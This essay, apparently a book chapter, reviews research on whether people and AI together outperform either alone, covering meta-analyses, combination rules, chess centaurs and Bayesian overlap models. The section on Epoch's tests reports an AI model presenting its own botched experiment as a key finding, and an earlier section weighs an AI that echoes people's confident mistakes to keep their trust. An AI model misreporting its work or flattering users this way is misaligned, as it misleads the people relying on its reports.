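If the person makes the final decision, the AI has to be right where the person is weak, and the person has to listen to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that these two requirements conflict. In their model, a person who feels confident ignores the AI. A person who feels unsure follows it with probability $r$, the share of cases where they feel confident in which the AI agrees with them. This assumption is based on studies suggesting that people judge an AI largely by whether it contradicts them when they feel sure.

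Suppose a person is right half the time when unsure. An AI that specialises in those cases gets 90% of them right, but it agrees with the person on only 60% of the cases where they feel confident. The person will then be right in

$$0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 74\%$$

of the unsure cases. Another AI gets only 80% of the unsure cases right but agrees with the person on 95% of the confident ones. With its help the person is right in 78.5% of the unsure cases, because they follow the advice more often.

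Amin and colleagues tested several AIs on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. They used about 4,600 labels from a pilot study to simulate the people. Without an AI, the simulated people were right 65.1% of the time.

| What the AI was trained for | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| being right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
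| agreeing with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| the pair's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| two specialists, with the more confident one giving the advice | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained only to agree with people did harm. People trusted it because it agreed with them about parachutes and petrol pumps, and then followed its poor advice about dogs.

The system in the last row combines an AI that agrees with people and one that covers their weak spots. A person working with it got the best result of any pair, but the system alone would have been right 7.5 percentage points more often. This is augmentation without performance complementarity, and a person who cared only about accuracy should have accepted every recommendation. The AI trained for the pair's result achieved performance complementarity, since the pair was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the person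 alone and 65.0% for the AI alone. But that pair was only one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary AI alone. Amin and colleagues had also stopped training their models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for the person to contribute.

The tension remains even when the AI is very good. If a person is right in 90% of the cases where they feel confident, a perfect AI will contradict them in the other 10%, so in this model they will ignore one in ten of its recommendations when they are unsure. An AI that agreed with the person's confident mistakes would keep their full trust. In the model, this agreement doesn't make those decisions any worse, because a confident person ignores the AI anyway.

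Real people sometimes reconsider when an AI contradicts them, and an AI that echoes their confident mistakes removes that chance. A doctor who wants to find every tumour would be unlikely to choose an adviser that doesn't flag the tumours the doctor has confidently but wrongly ruled out. If the doctor found out, they would have no reason to treat the AI's agreement as evidence, and might stop trusting it on the scans where it could help.

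## Do people with AI beat the better of the two in experiments?

On average, people with AI do not beat the better of the two working alone, according to the widest survey of experiments with real people. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. These papers describe 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, giving 370 results in total.

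The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality. To pool them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' $g$, which is a difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. Measured against the better partner, it is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \max(\bar{x}_{\text{person}},\, \bar{x}_{\text{AI}})}{s}$$

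On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gap of 2.3 points. The pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, or 6.4 points on that test. The usual result was therefore augmentation without performance complementarity.

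The results varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments and not from chance. Two differences mattered most:

| Kind of experiment | Pair against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People chose from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The person alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
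| The AI alone beat the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Pairs did better at creating than at deciding, but only 34 results came from creation tasks and their interval includes zero, so they don't show that pairs beat the better partner at creating. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and an AI can fill in the routine parts. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval too wide to show a gain.

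The seven clinical studies in the previous section follow the pattern in the last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. But part of the pattern is arithmetic. In the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the people who classified birds were already better than their AI, so any improvement put them ahead of both the AI and their own unaided performance. Those who looked for fake hotel reviews had to improve by 18 points just to match their AI.

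All of these experiments predate current models, and researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble how people use AI at work. The survey also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues doubt that unpublished successes have made the average too low, since journals would be more likely to favour successful experiments.

### Finding out whether the AI was right

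A person can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out whether its answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the same 74 studies told participants the right answer after each case. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and were never told how they had done.

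| Experiments | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The numbers are again Hedges' $g$ comparing the human-AI pair with the better partner alone, with 95% credible intervals. Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback and better results when they did, perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

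The evidence is limited. Both positive estimates have intervals that include zero, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 results. Across all the experiments, the data were about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it does not, which is weak support. In the experiments with explanations, they were 21 times as likely. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues say that only new experiments could show whether feedback is the cause. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, makes a stronger claim and describes the earlier verdict as overly pessimistic.

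Even if feedback works, many jobs offer little of it. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a scan may not find out for years, if ever.

### Running a shop's stock with a language model

One recent experiment did find a clear gain in a task where people see results as they go. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people in a classroom played a game in which they decided how much of a product to order each period. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much adds storage costs. The score was the player's profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had leftover stock. Each player had three products, with a different kind of help for each.

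| Who decided | With what help | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | an ordering formula | 0.466 |
| Person | the formula and a language model's advice, with its reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model | the formula and a person's comments every four periods | 0.464 |
| Language model | the formula | 0.482 |
| Formula | none | 0.376 |

In Baek and colleagues' experiment, the better of the person and the language model for each product averaged 0.484. The pair's 0.534 was about 10% higher. The model alone did slightly better than the people, and the pair still beat both, which is the opposite of the usual result in the older experiments.

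However, the "person alone" in this comparison had the formula's recommendation. Nobody played without help, so the experiment shows what a language model adds for someone who already has a formula. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies now work this way.

People helped most when something unusual happened. For one product, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as on their way, so it ordered too little. The language model did not always detect the problem, and players who noticed it ordered more. They could do this only when they made the final decision. When they could only comment, the score was no higher than the model's own, though Baek and colleagues warn that a better way of passing on comments might change this.

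The average score for people working with an AI can beat both the AI's score and the people's average alone, even if no pair beats its better member. Suppose half the players would score 0.3 alone, half would score 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weak players copy the AI and the strong players ignore it, the average with AI is 0.55. That beats the players' own average of 0.45 and the AI's 0.5, but the weak players only match the AI and the strong players score what they would have scored alone.

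Baek and colleagues could not observe the same person playing the same product both with and without the model. They proved a lower limit instead. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most $t$, and $F_b(t)$ the share who score at most $t$ with the AI's advice. Then

$$\text{share of people who gain} \;\ge\; \max_t\,\big[F_a(t) - F_b(t)\big]$$

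Suppose 70% of people could reach at most 0.5 without combining their judgement with the AI's, and only 30% stay at or below 0.5 when they combine them. Then combining must have raised at least 40% of people above 0.5. For the three products, the estimated minimum shares were 60%, 30% and 36%. With about 20 people in each group, a gap of 10 to 20 points could easily arise by chance, so the 60% is much stronger evidence than the other two. The average gain per person was also clear only for the first product, and it was slightly negative for the second. Some people probably gained from the advice while others lost.

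Another recent study of teams was less encouraging. In Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, teams assessed whether published social science results could be reproduced, and those with AI help did no better than those without it. The study included teams led by an AI but no AI working alone, so it could not have shown performance complementarity.

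### Combining answers that people and AI give separately

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person usually saw the AI's answer and then decided. In another approach, the person and the AI answer separately, and a rule combines their answers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers applied this rule to recorded answers from ten data sets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and false headlines. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

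The reason lies in what happened after a disagreement:

| | Person who received the AI's advice | Second person deciding independently |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People given advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from the AI's mistakes, but they also missed most of its good advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the second person's greater willingness to side with it helped overall.

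The rule does not always beat the AI alone. It departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $q$, and all three err independently, the rule beats the AI exactly when

$$q < \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two people who agree on a yes-or-no question are right. For people who are right 70% of the time, that chance is about 84%, so they can improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time. For people who are right 60% of the time, it is 69%, and the same AI would do better without them. In the hotel-review data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues used, people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so by this formula the rule would be right about 69% of the time.

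The comparison with advice also gives the rule an advantage, because the rule uses more human work. A second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. A majority vote among people is a fairer comparison. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the rule was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote in six data sets, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But the second person can overrule a first person who disagrees with the AI, so the rule breaks the centaur model's requirement that the person being helped always has the final say.

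Combining separate answers can also work when there are thousands of possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models from 2023 and 2024, on 2,133 written cases. Each doctor or model ranked possible diagnoses. A diagnosis in place $r$ earned $w/r$ points, where the weight $w$ reflected how accurate that source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the most points came first in the combined ranking.

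Suppose a doctor has weight 1 and lists pneumonia, then asthma. A model has weight 1.2 and lists heart failure, then pneumonia. Pneumonia gets $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$ points and heart failure gets 1.2, so pneumonia ranks first overall even though the model, the more accurate source, put it second.

Adding even one doctor improved every model, as well as the five models combined, although most of the models were better than the average doctor. A single doctor named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model left it off its list. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they seldom made the same mistake, so wrong answers rarely received enough points to win. Two models made the same mistake more often.

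The doctors never saw the models' answers, so the study did not test whether they would have used them well. Zöller and colleagues also caution that an editorial board chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and that the gain in a real clinic would probably be smaller. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%.

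A rule can also take account of how sure everyone is about each case. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a test in which 171 neuroscientists and three language models each saw two versions of a research summary, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Write $x_i = 1$ if partner $i$ picks the first version and $-1$ if they pick the second, and $c_i$ for their confidence. The combined probability that the first version is real is roughly

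$$\sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, c_i\, x_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability and the weights $\beta_i$ come from earlier answers. If a model with weight 2 picks the first version with confidence 0.4, and a person with weight 1 picks the second with confidence 0.9, the sum is $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ and the team picks the second.

Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models, though each model was better than the people. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. In a second task, recognising objects in blurred photographs, adding a person improved the teams of models whether or not the researchers used confidence.

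Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that no combining rule is safe for every possible pair of partners, but these weights were fitted to the partners in question. Yáñez and colleagues also deliberately favored the people by using Llama 2 models, which were not the best at this task, and questions on which the gap between people and models was smaller. They expected that a person could add little to a vastly better AI.

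### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Developers need people to check what AI systems produce, and this checking has become a common test of whether people and AI can do better together. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI that checks facts with a search engine and ran it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They measured its confidence by having it judge each sentence up to 50 times and taking the share of judgements that agreed. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

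Jain and colleagues then used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the people's answer otherwise. The people's answers were used for 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's answers there raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose 62% because it worked best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

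Next they tried nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict, significantly raised accuracy. People then did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

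Some of that last rise may have come from practice, because the people who saw the evidence worked later than the unaided group and many could have taken part before. In a final round, practised people without help reached a combined 90.3%. The evidence made no significant difference in that round, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate, so more experience does not necessarily make people better at using an AI's advice.

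Two follow-up projects tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks:

| Study | People | AI | Change from sending doubtful cases to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | 80.6% | 87.7% | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, May 2026 | 49.9% | 68.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues, October 2026 | 62.5% | 65.3% | −0.3 points on average |

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, about one question fewer. The improvement came mostly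 from people accepting the AI's right answers, and they did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks where people could contribute more, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. On 12.7% of 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew whether to pick the group's answer or Sonnet's would have scored 78.0%. People were also more useful partners for an AI than another AI would have been, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes.

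None of the rules for choosing between people and AI worked consistently. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and partner. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined results averaged 0.3 points below the better partner's.

People who were given help became less useful as a check on the AI. In one kind of help, Gemini split each question into parts and usually filled in its own answers. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% with this help, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove that the help caused the fall, though the fall is large. The help worked by the usual measure of augmentation, but people who had it made fewer of the corrections that a pair needs to beat the AI.

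### Helping one person and replacing another

Outside the laboratory, AI often changes how many people do a job as well as how well they do it. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women (full results in Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026), an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them with the AI's help, and two read those with the highest scores.

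Radiologists with the AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though this could be chance. In interim results, the number of readings was 44% lower. The AI helps the radiologist who still reads the mammogram, but it mostly replaces the second radiologist.

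The trial compared the old system with the new one, which is the comparison a hospital needs. It had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it cannot show performance complementarity. It also had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it does not measure how much the AI improved a single reader.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, report a similar result at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work on real product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Brent Orrell, in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, reports a gain of 0.37 standard deviations for individuals with AI in an earlier version of the study.

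This is good evidence of augmentation, because the experiment also included individuals working without AI. But nobody tested what the AI would have produced by itself, so the experiment cannot show whether the professionals improved on its output. It also doesn't show what would happen to the second member of the pair. A manager could give each person an AI and a separate project, or decide that one person is enough.

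## Does the person still add anything as AI improves?

Chess has one of the longest records of what happens to a person's contribution as the machine improves. Players have worked with programs since the programs were weaker than the best humans, and the programs are now far stronger.

### Centaur chess

In June 1998, a year after IBM's Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León in the first match of what he called advanced chess. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the program Fritz 5. The six-game match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov later wrote that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match suggests that the programs gave more help to the player who was weaker at calculation, but no program played alone, so it can't show that a player with a program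 was better than the program by itself.

In 2005 a sponsor from Abu Dhabi began a series of online freestyle tournaments, which allowed any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs playing as ZackS won the first, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Zorchamp, an entry built on the specialised chess machine Hydra, won the second. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won two of the next six, and Jiri Dufek, Dagh Nielsen, Anson Williams and Eros Riccio won the others. None of these people was a leading player at ordinary chess, so working with programs evidently took a different skill from playing without them.

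The amateurs' one tournament win cannot support the much broader claim that people often repeat. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working is superior to a strong computer alone. As late as 2018 the writer James Bridle said that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. The win also came in 2005, when programs still had weaknesses that people could find. In November of that year the grandmaster Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in a serious game, the last known human win against a top program under normal conditions.

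The chess program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 in 2006. Three years later, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs (people playing with a program's help) over programs alone. In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machine. That year, a program playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. This is more direct evidence than most because programs and centaurs entered the same event, but it is only one tournament.

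Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, continues to pair people with engines, because its international federation allows them. At world championship level, roughly nine games in ten or more now end in draws. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so there may be little left for anyone to add. Suppose a player's own ideas turn 5 draws in every 100 into wins and never cause a loss. The player then scores 52.5%, which in the usual rating system is an advantage of

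$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.525}{0.475} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

That is a very small difference in chess. The draws suggest that whatever a person adds now seldom changes the result. They don't show that the players add nothing, since no unaided engine enters these championships and a few people still win more games than others.

### Evidence that counts twice

A chess player and an engine look at the same board, so the player has no information that the engine lacks. A doctor may have some. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), at MIT and Northwestern University, separate what an AI's information could add from what people lose by using it badly. If $H$ is the person's information and $A$ the AI's, then

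$$L_{\text{person}} - L_{\text{pair}} = v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty}$$

The *marginal value* $v(A \mid H)$ is how much the AI's information would reduce a person's loss if they already had $H$ and used both perfectly. The penalty is how far the person's real decisions fall short of those perfect ones. The equation holds for squared error and several other common measures of loss. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the AI makes the person's decisions worse.

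An AI that is useless alone can have a high marginal value. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. Among 100,000 people:

| | Ill (100) | Healthy (99,900) | Chance that a flagged person is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the doctor, or by the AI | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
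| Flagged by both, if they err independently | 49 | 10 | 83.1% |

Suppose the hospital treats only people who are more likely to be ill than not. A flag from just the doctor or just the AI is never enough for treatment, so if the hospital relied on either alone, all 100 ill people would go untreated. Using both, it treats the 59 people flagged by both, 49 of whom are ill.

This works only if the doctor and the AI make their mistakes for different reasons. If both judge the same X-ray and the same harmless shadows mislead them, the AI will flag exactly the people the doctor has flagged. The chance of illness is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%. The hospital would then treat 999 healthy people. Economists call the doctor's mistake *correlation neglect*, and experiments have found it in people who combine information from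 several sources.

### Three patterns

To study what happens as AI improves, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues imagine that a person and an AI estimate some quantity from many small, independent clues. Each of them averages the clues they have. Information overlap, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Write $h$ for the amount of information in the person's clues, $a$ for the amount in the AI's, and $p$ for what everyone knew beforehand. The expected squared errors are

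$$L_{\text{person}} = \frac{1}{p+h}, \qquad L_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{p+a}, \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda a}{T^2}$$

where $T = p+h+a$. The formula for the pair assumes a person who knows how accurate each average is but neglects the overlap. Its first term is the error they would have if no clue were shared, and its second is the cost of sharing.

There are three patterns, depending on the overlap. With $p = h = 1$, the best decision-maker changes as follows when the AI's information $a$ grows:

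| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | never | $a$ up to 1.55 | $a$ above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | $a$ below 0.68 | $a$ from 0.68 to 1.10 | $a$ above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | $a$ below 1 | never | $a$ above 1 |

When more than half of a weak AI's clues repeat what the person already knows, counting those clues twice does more harm than the new clues do good. A stronger AI can make up for this if the overlap is moderate. If the overlap is above 75%, the AI becomes better than the person before it becomes useful to them, so they should not work together at any stage.

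In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually performs best. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that show which of the AI's information is new.

### Would a perfectly rational user always gain?

In the same model, a person who uses the AI perfectly always does better with it than without it. This is the standard result that extra information never hurts a rational person. The AI alone is never the best choice, because such a person can copy its answer and so never has to do worse than the AI.

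How much better they do is another matter. With 45% overlap and $p = h = 1$, the errors are:

| | AI as informative as the person | AI twice as informative |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Person who double-counts, with the AI | 0.433 | 0.363 |
| Perfectly rational person, with the AI | 0.420 | 0.331 |

When the AI is twice as informative as the person, even combining the two perfectly improves on the AI alone by only about half a percent. By then the AI has 90% of the person's clues, and once it has all of them, the rational person can only match it. The model also leaves out the time the person spends, which could easily outweigh a half-percent gain.

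A perfectly rational user would need to know exactly how their own mistakes and the AI's are related, and few people could know this without long records of both. Even then, the AI's answer alone leaves out some of the information behind it. Suppose a doctor and an AI each have two clues, one of which they share. If the doctor sees only the AI's average, the best they can do is average it with their own, which counts the shared clue twice. Counting each of the three clues once would reduce the squared error by about 11%. An AI that showed the doctor the clue they lacked would therefore help more than one that gave only its conclusion.

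The claim that automation is inevitable also depends on what the AI can find out. The formulas imply that the AI alone beats a person who double-counts exactly when

$$f > \frac12\left(1 + \frac{h}{p+a}\right)$$

where $f$ is the share of the person's clues that the AI also has. The right-hand side is always more than one half. So if at least half of what a person knows stays out of the AI's reach, the AI alone never wins, however strong it becomes and however badly the person neglects the overlap. A doctor who learns most of what matters by examining the patient would be in this position.

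Amin, Bennouna and colleagues allow for clues that an AI cannot reach. But they hold $\lambda$ fixed while the AI grows, and under that assumption the AI keeps acquiring the person's clues until it has enough of them to win. Whether this happens in a real job depends on factors such as sensors, recordings and access to files. An AI that listens to every consultation can acquire clues in a day that it would never get by improving at reading X-rays.

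The model also covers only one of the many mistakes people can make when using AI, which is neglecting the overlap. People who make this mistake still give a strong AI a great deal of weight. The clinicians who rejected an AI's right answers gave it too little, and people who do that would do badly for a different reason. The model's thresholds are not forecasts for any particular job, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in one.

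### Two tests from late 2026

Recent tests of current AI point in different directions. In a study that appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system uses AI to imitate a panel of clinical experts, as Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

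| Cases | Doctors with reference materials | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 36% | 83% |
| More typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

The gap is very large, but the doctors in this comparison worked without the AI, so it doesn't show what they would add to it. The AI missed 17% of the hard cases. What the doctors would add depends on how many of those they got right, which the totals don't show.

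The simulation also gave the doctors little chance to use their own observations. Like the AI, they got their information by asking for it, and they couldn't see how a patient walked into the room. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. This could show whether the AI keeps its lead when doctors can examine their patients, but measuring what doctors and the AI achieve together would require doctors to use it.

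Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

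Scores like these still count as failures because someone has to find and fix the errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the October round, which used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and an employee who trusted the write-up would have published the mistake.

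People at Epoch still have plenty to contribute, but the test doesn't measure how much the AI helps them. If an employee needs ten hours to write a report, and checking and repairing the AI's version takes seven, the AI saves three hours. If its errors are so well hidden that finding them takes twelve hours, the employee would finish sooner by starting from scratch.

The two tests probably gave different results for several reasons. Microsoft's cases each had an expected diagnosis, while Epoch's staff judged open-ended work by their own standards. The doctors were generalists facing cases chosen for their difficulty, whereas Epoch's staff do these tasks regularly. Microsoft also counted how often the AI was right, while at Epoch one serious fault was enough to spoil a report. An AI can be much better than most people at finding an answer and still produce work that an expert has to correct.

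Epoch's experience also suggests that this need can disappear one task at a time. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed the task of making a basic chart because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The need for people to check the work may last longer, because in the November round the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

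### When the AI is better at everything

A person who is worse than an AI at every task can still add to what the two get done, provided the AI's time is scarce. Economists call the reason *comparative advantage*. Suppose a clinic has to read a scan and write a letter for each patient:

| In one hour | Scans read | Letters written |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 30 |
| Doctor | 6 | 12 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI do equally good work, and each patient needs one scan read and one letter written. The AI takes 1 minute to read a scan and 2 to write a letter, so it can handle 20 patients an hour alone. The doctor takes 10 minutes to read a scan and 5 to write a letter, so the doctor can handle 4. If each handles their own patients, they get through 24 in an hour. They can get through 28 if the doctor writes only letters, because letters take the AI longer than scans but take the doctor less time.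 The doctor then writes 12 letters, while the AI reads all 28 scans in 28 minutes and writes the other 16 letters in 32.

Measured in patients per hour, this is performance complementarity, since 28 is more than 20. The AI also complements the doctor in the economists' sense, up to a point, because an hour of the doctor's work adds 4 patients when there is no AI and 8 when the AI has at least 12 minutes to spare for scans. More AI time than that doesn't raise the figure.

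By this argument the doctor always has something useful to do, but may not earn a living from it. In an hour, the doctor does work for eight patients that would take the AI 24 minutes. If AI time costs the clinic £500 an hour, the clinic gains by paying the doctor any rate below £200 an hour. If AI time costs £10 an hour and the clinic can buy as much as it likes, the doctor's hour is worth £4. Dividing the work also gains only four patients an hour, and a clumsy handover between the doctor and the AI could cancel that out. Comparative advantage protects people only while AI time is expensive compared with what it produces. AI time can become cheap, as it has in chess, where a very strong engine now runs on a phone.

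A person with private information complements the AI by supplying what it lacks, and cheap AI time doesn't remove that role. In the rare-disease example, a thousand copies of the same AI would make the same false alarms, so only evidence from elsewhere would help. The doctor could provide that evidence without making the decision, by entering their own finding and letting a program combine it with the AI's. This would avoid double-counting if the program had good records to learn from. In the shop-stock experiment, however, letting people decide worked better than having them only supply information, which they could do only through comments.

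A person is also the source of the goal, which gives him both information and a claim to decide. The retired man knows how much he minds having a bill handled for him, and until the AI knows this too, he supplies information, just as the doctor does. The AI may eventually learn everything he could tell it, which is the problem of fully updated deference. But it is also his money and his life. Even an AI that could predict his every preference would be acting for him, so he has a claim to decide whether or not he is good at it. For much the same reason, chess players still want to choose their own moves, though engines can find the best one without them.

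Authority and responsibility are also reasons to keep a doctor involved, even if the doctor doesn't improve the diagnosis. A patient may want treatment from someone who can explain a decision and answer for it, and the law may require a doctor's signature. Requiring a doctor may even make the diagnosis worse. In the model with 45% overlap, an AI twice as informative as the person has an error of 0.333, which rises to 0.363 when a person who double-counts makes the final decision. A hospital could reasonably accept the higher error to have someone accountable, but it should know that the person isn't making the decisions more accurate.

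A hospital that pays a doctor to take responsibility for AI diagnoses may also not get meaningful oversight. A doctor who must sign 200 of them a day is responsible in name only, like Doctorow's freelancer with the 64-page supplement. The hospital or the developer could take legal responsibility instead, without anyone pretending to review each case. But a doctor with enough time and the power to stop the system can improve the results by catching a rare but disastrous failure. A test on a few hundred ordinary cases would probably miss that benefit.

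Each time AI improves, an employer who keeps people only for their accuracy will have less reason to keep them. But someone who pays his own bills is entitled to keep doing so, even if he makes more mistakes than an AI that errs once in a hundred.

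## How could anyone verify that an AI complements a person?

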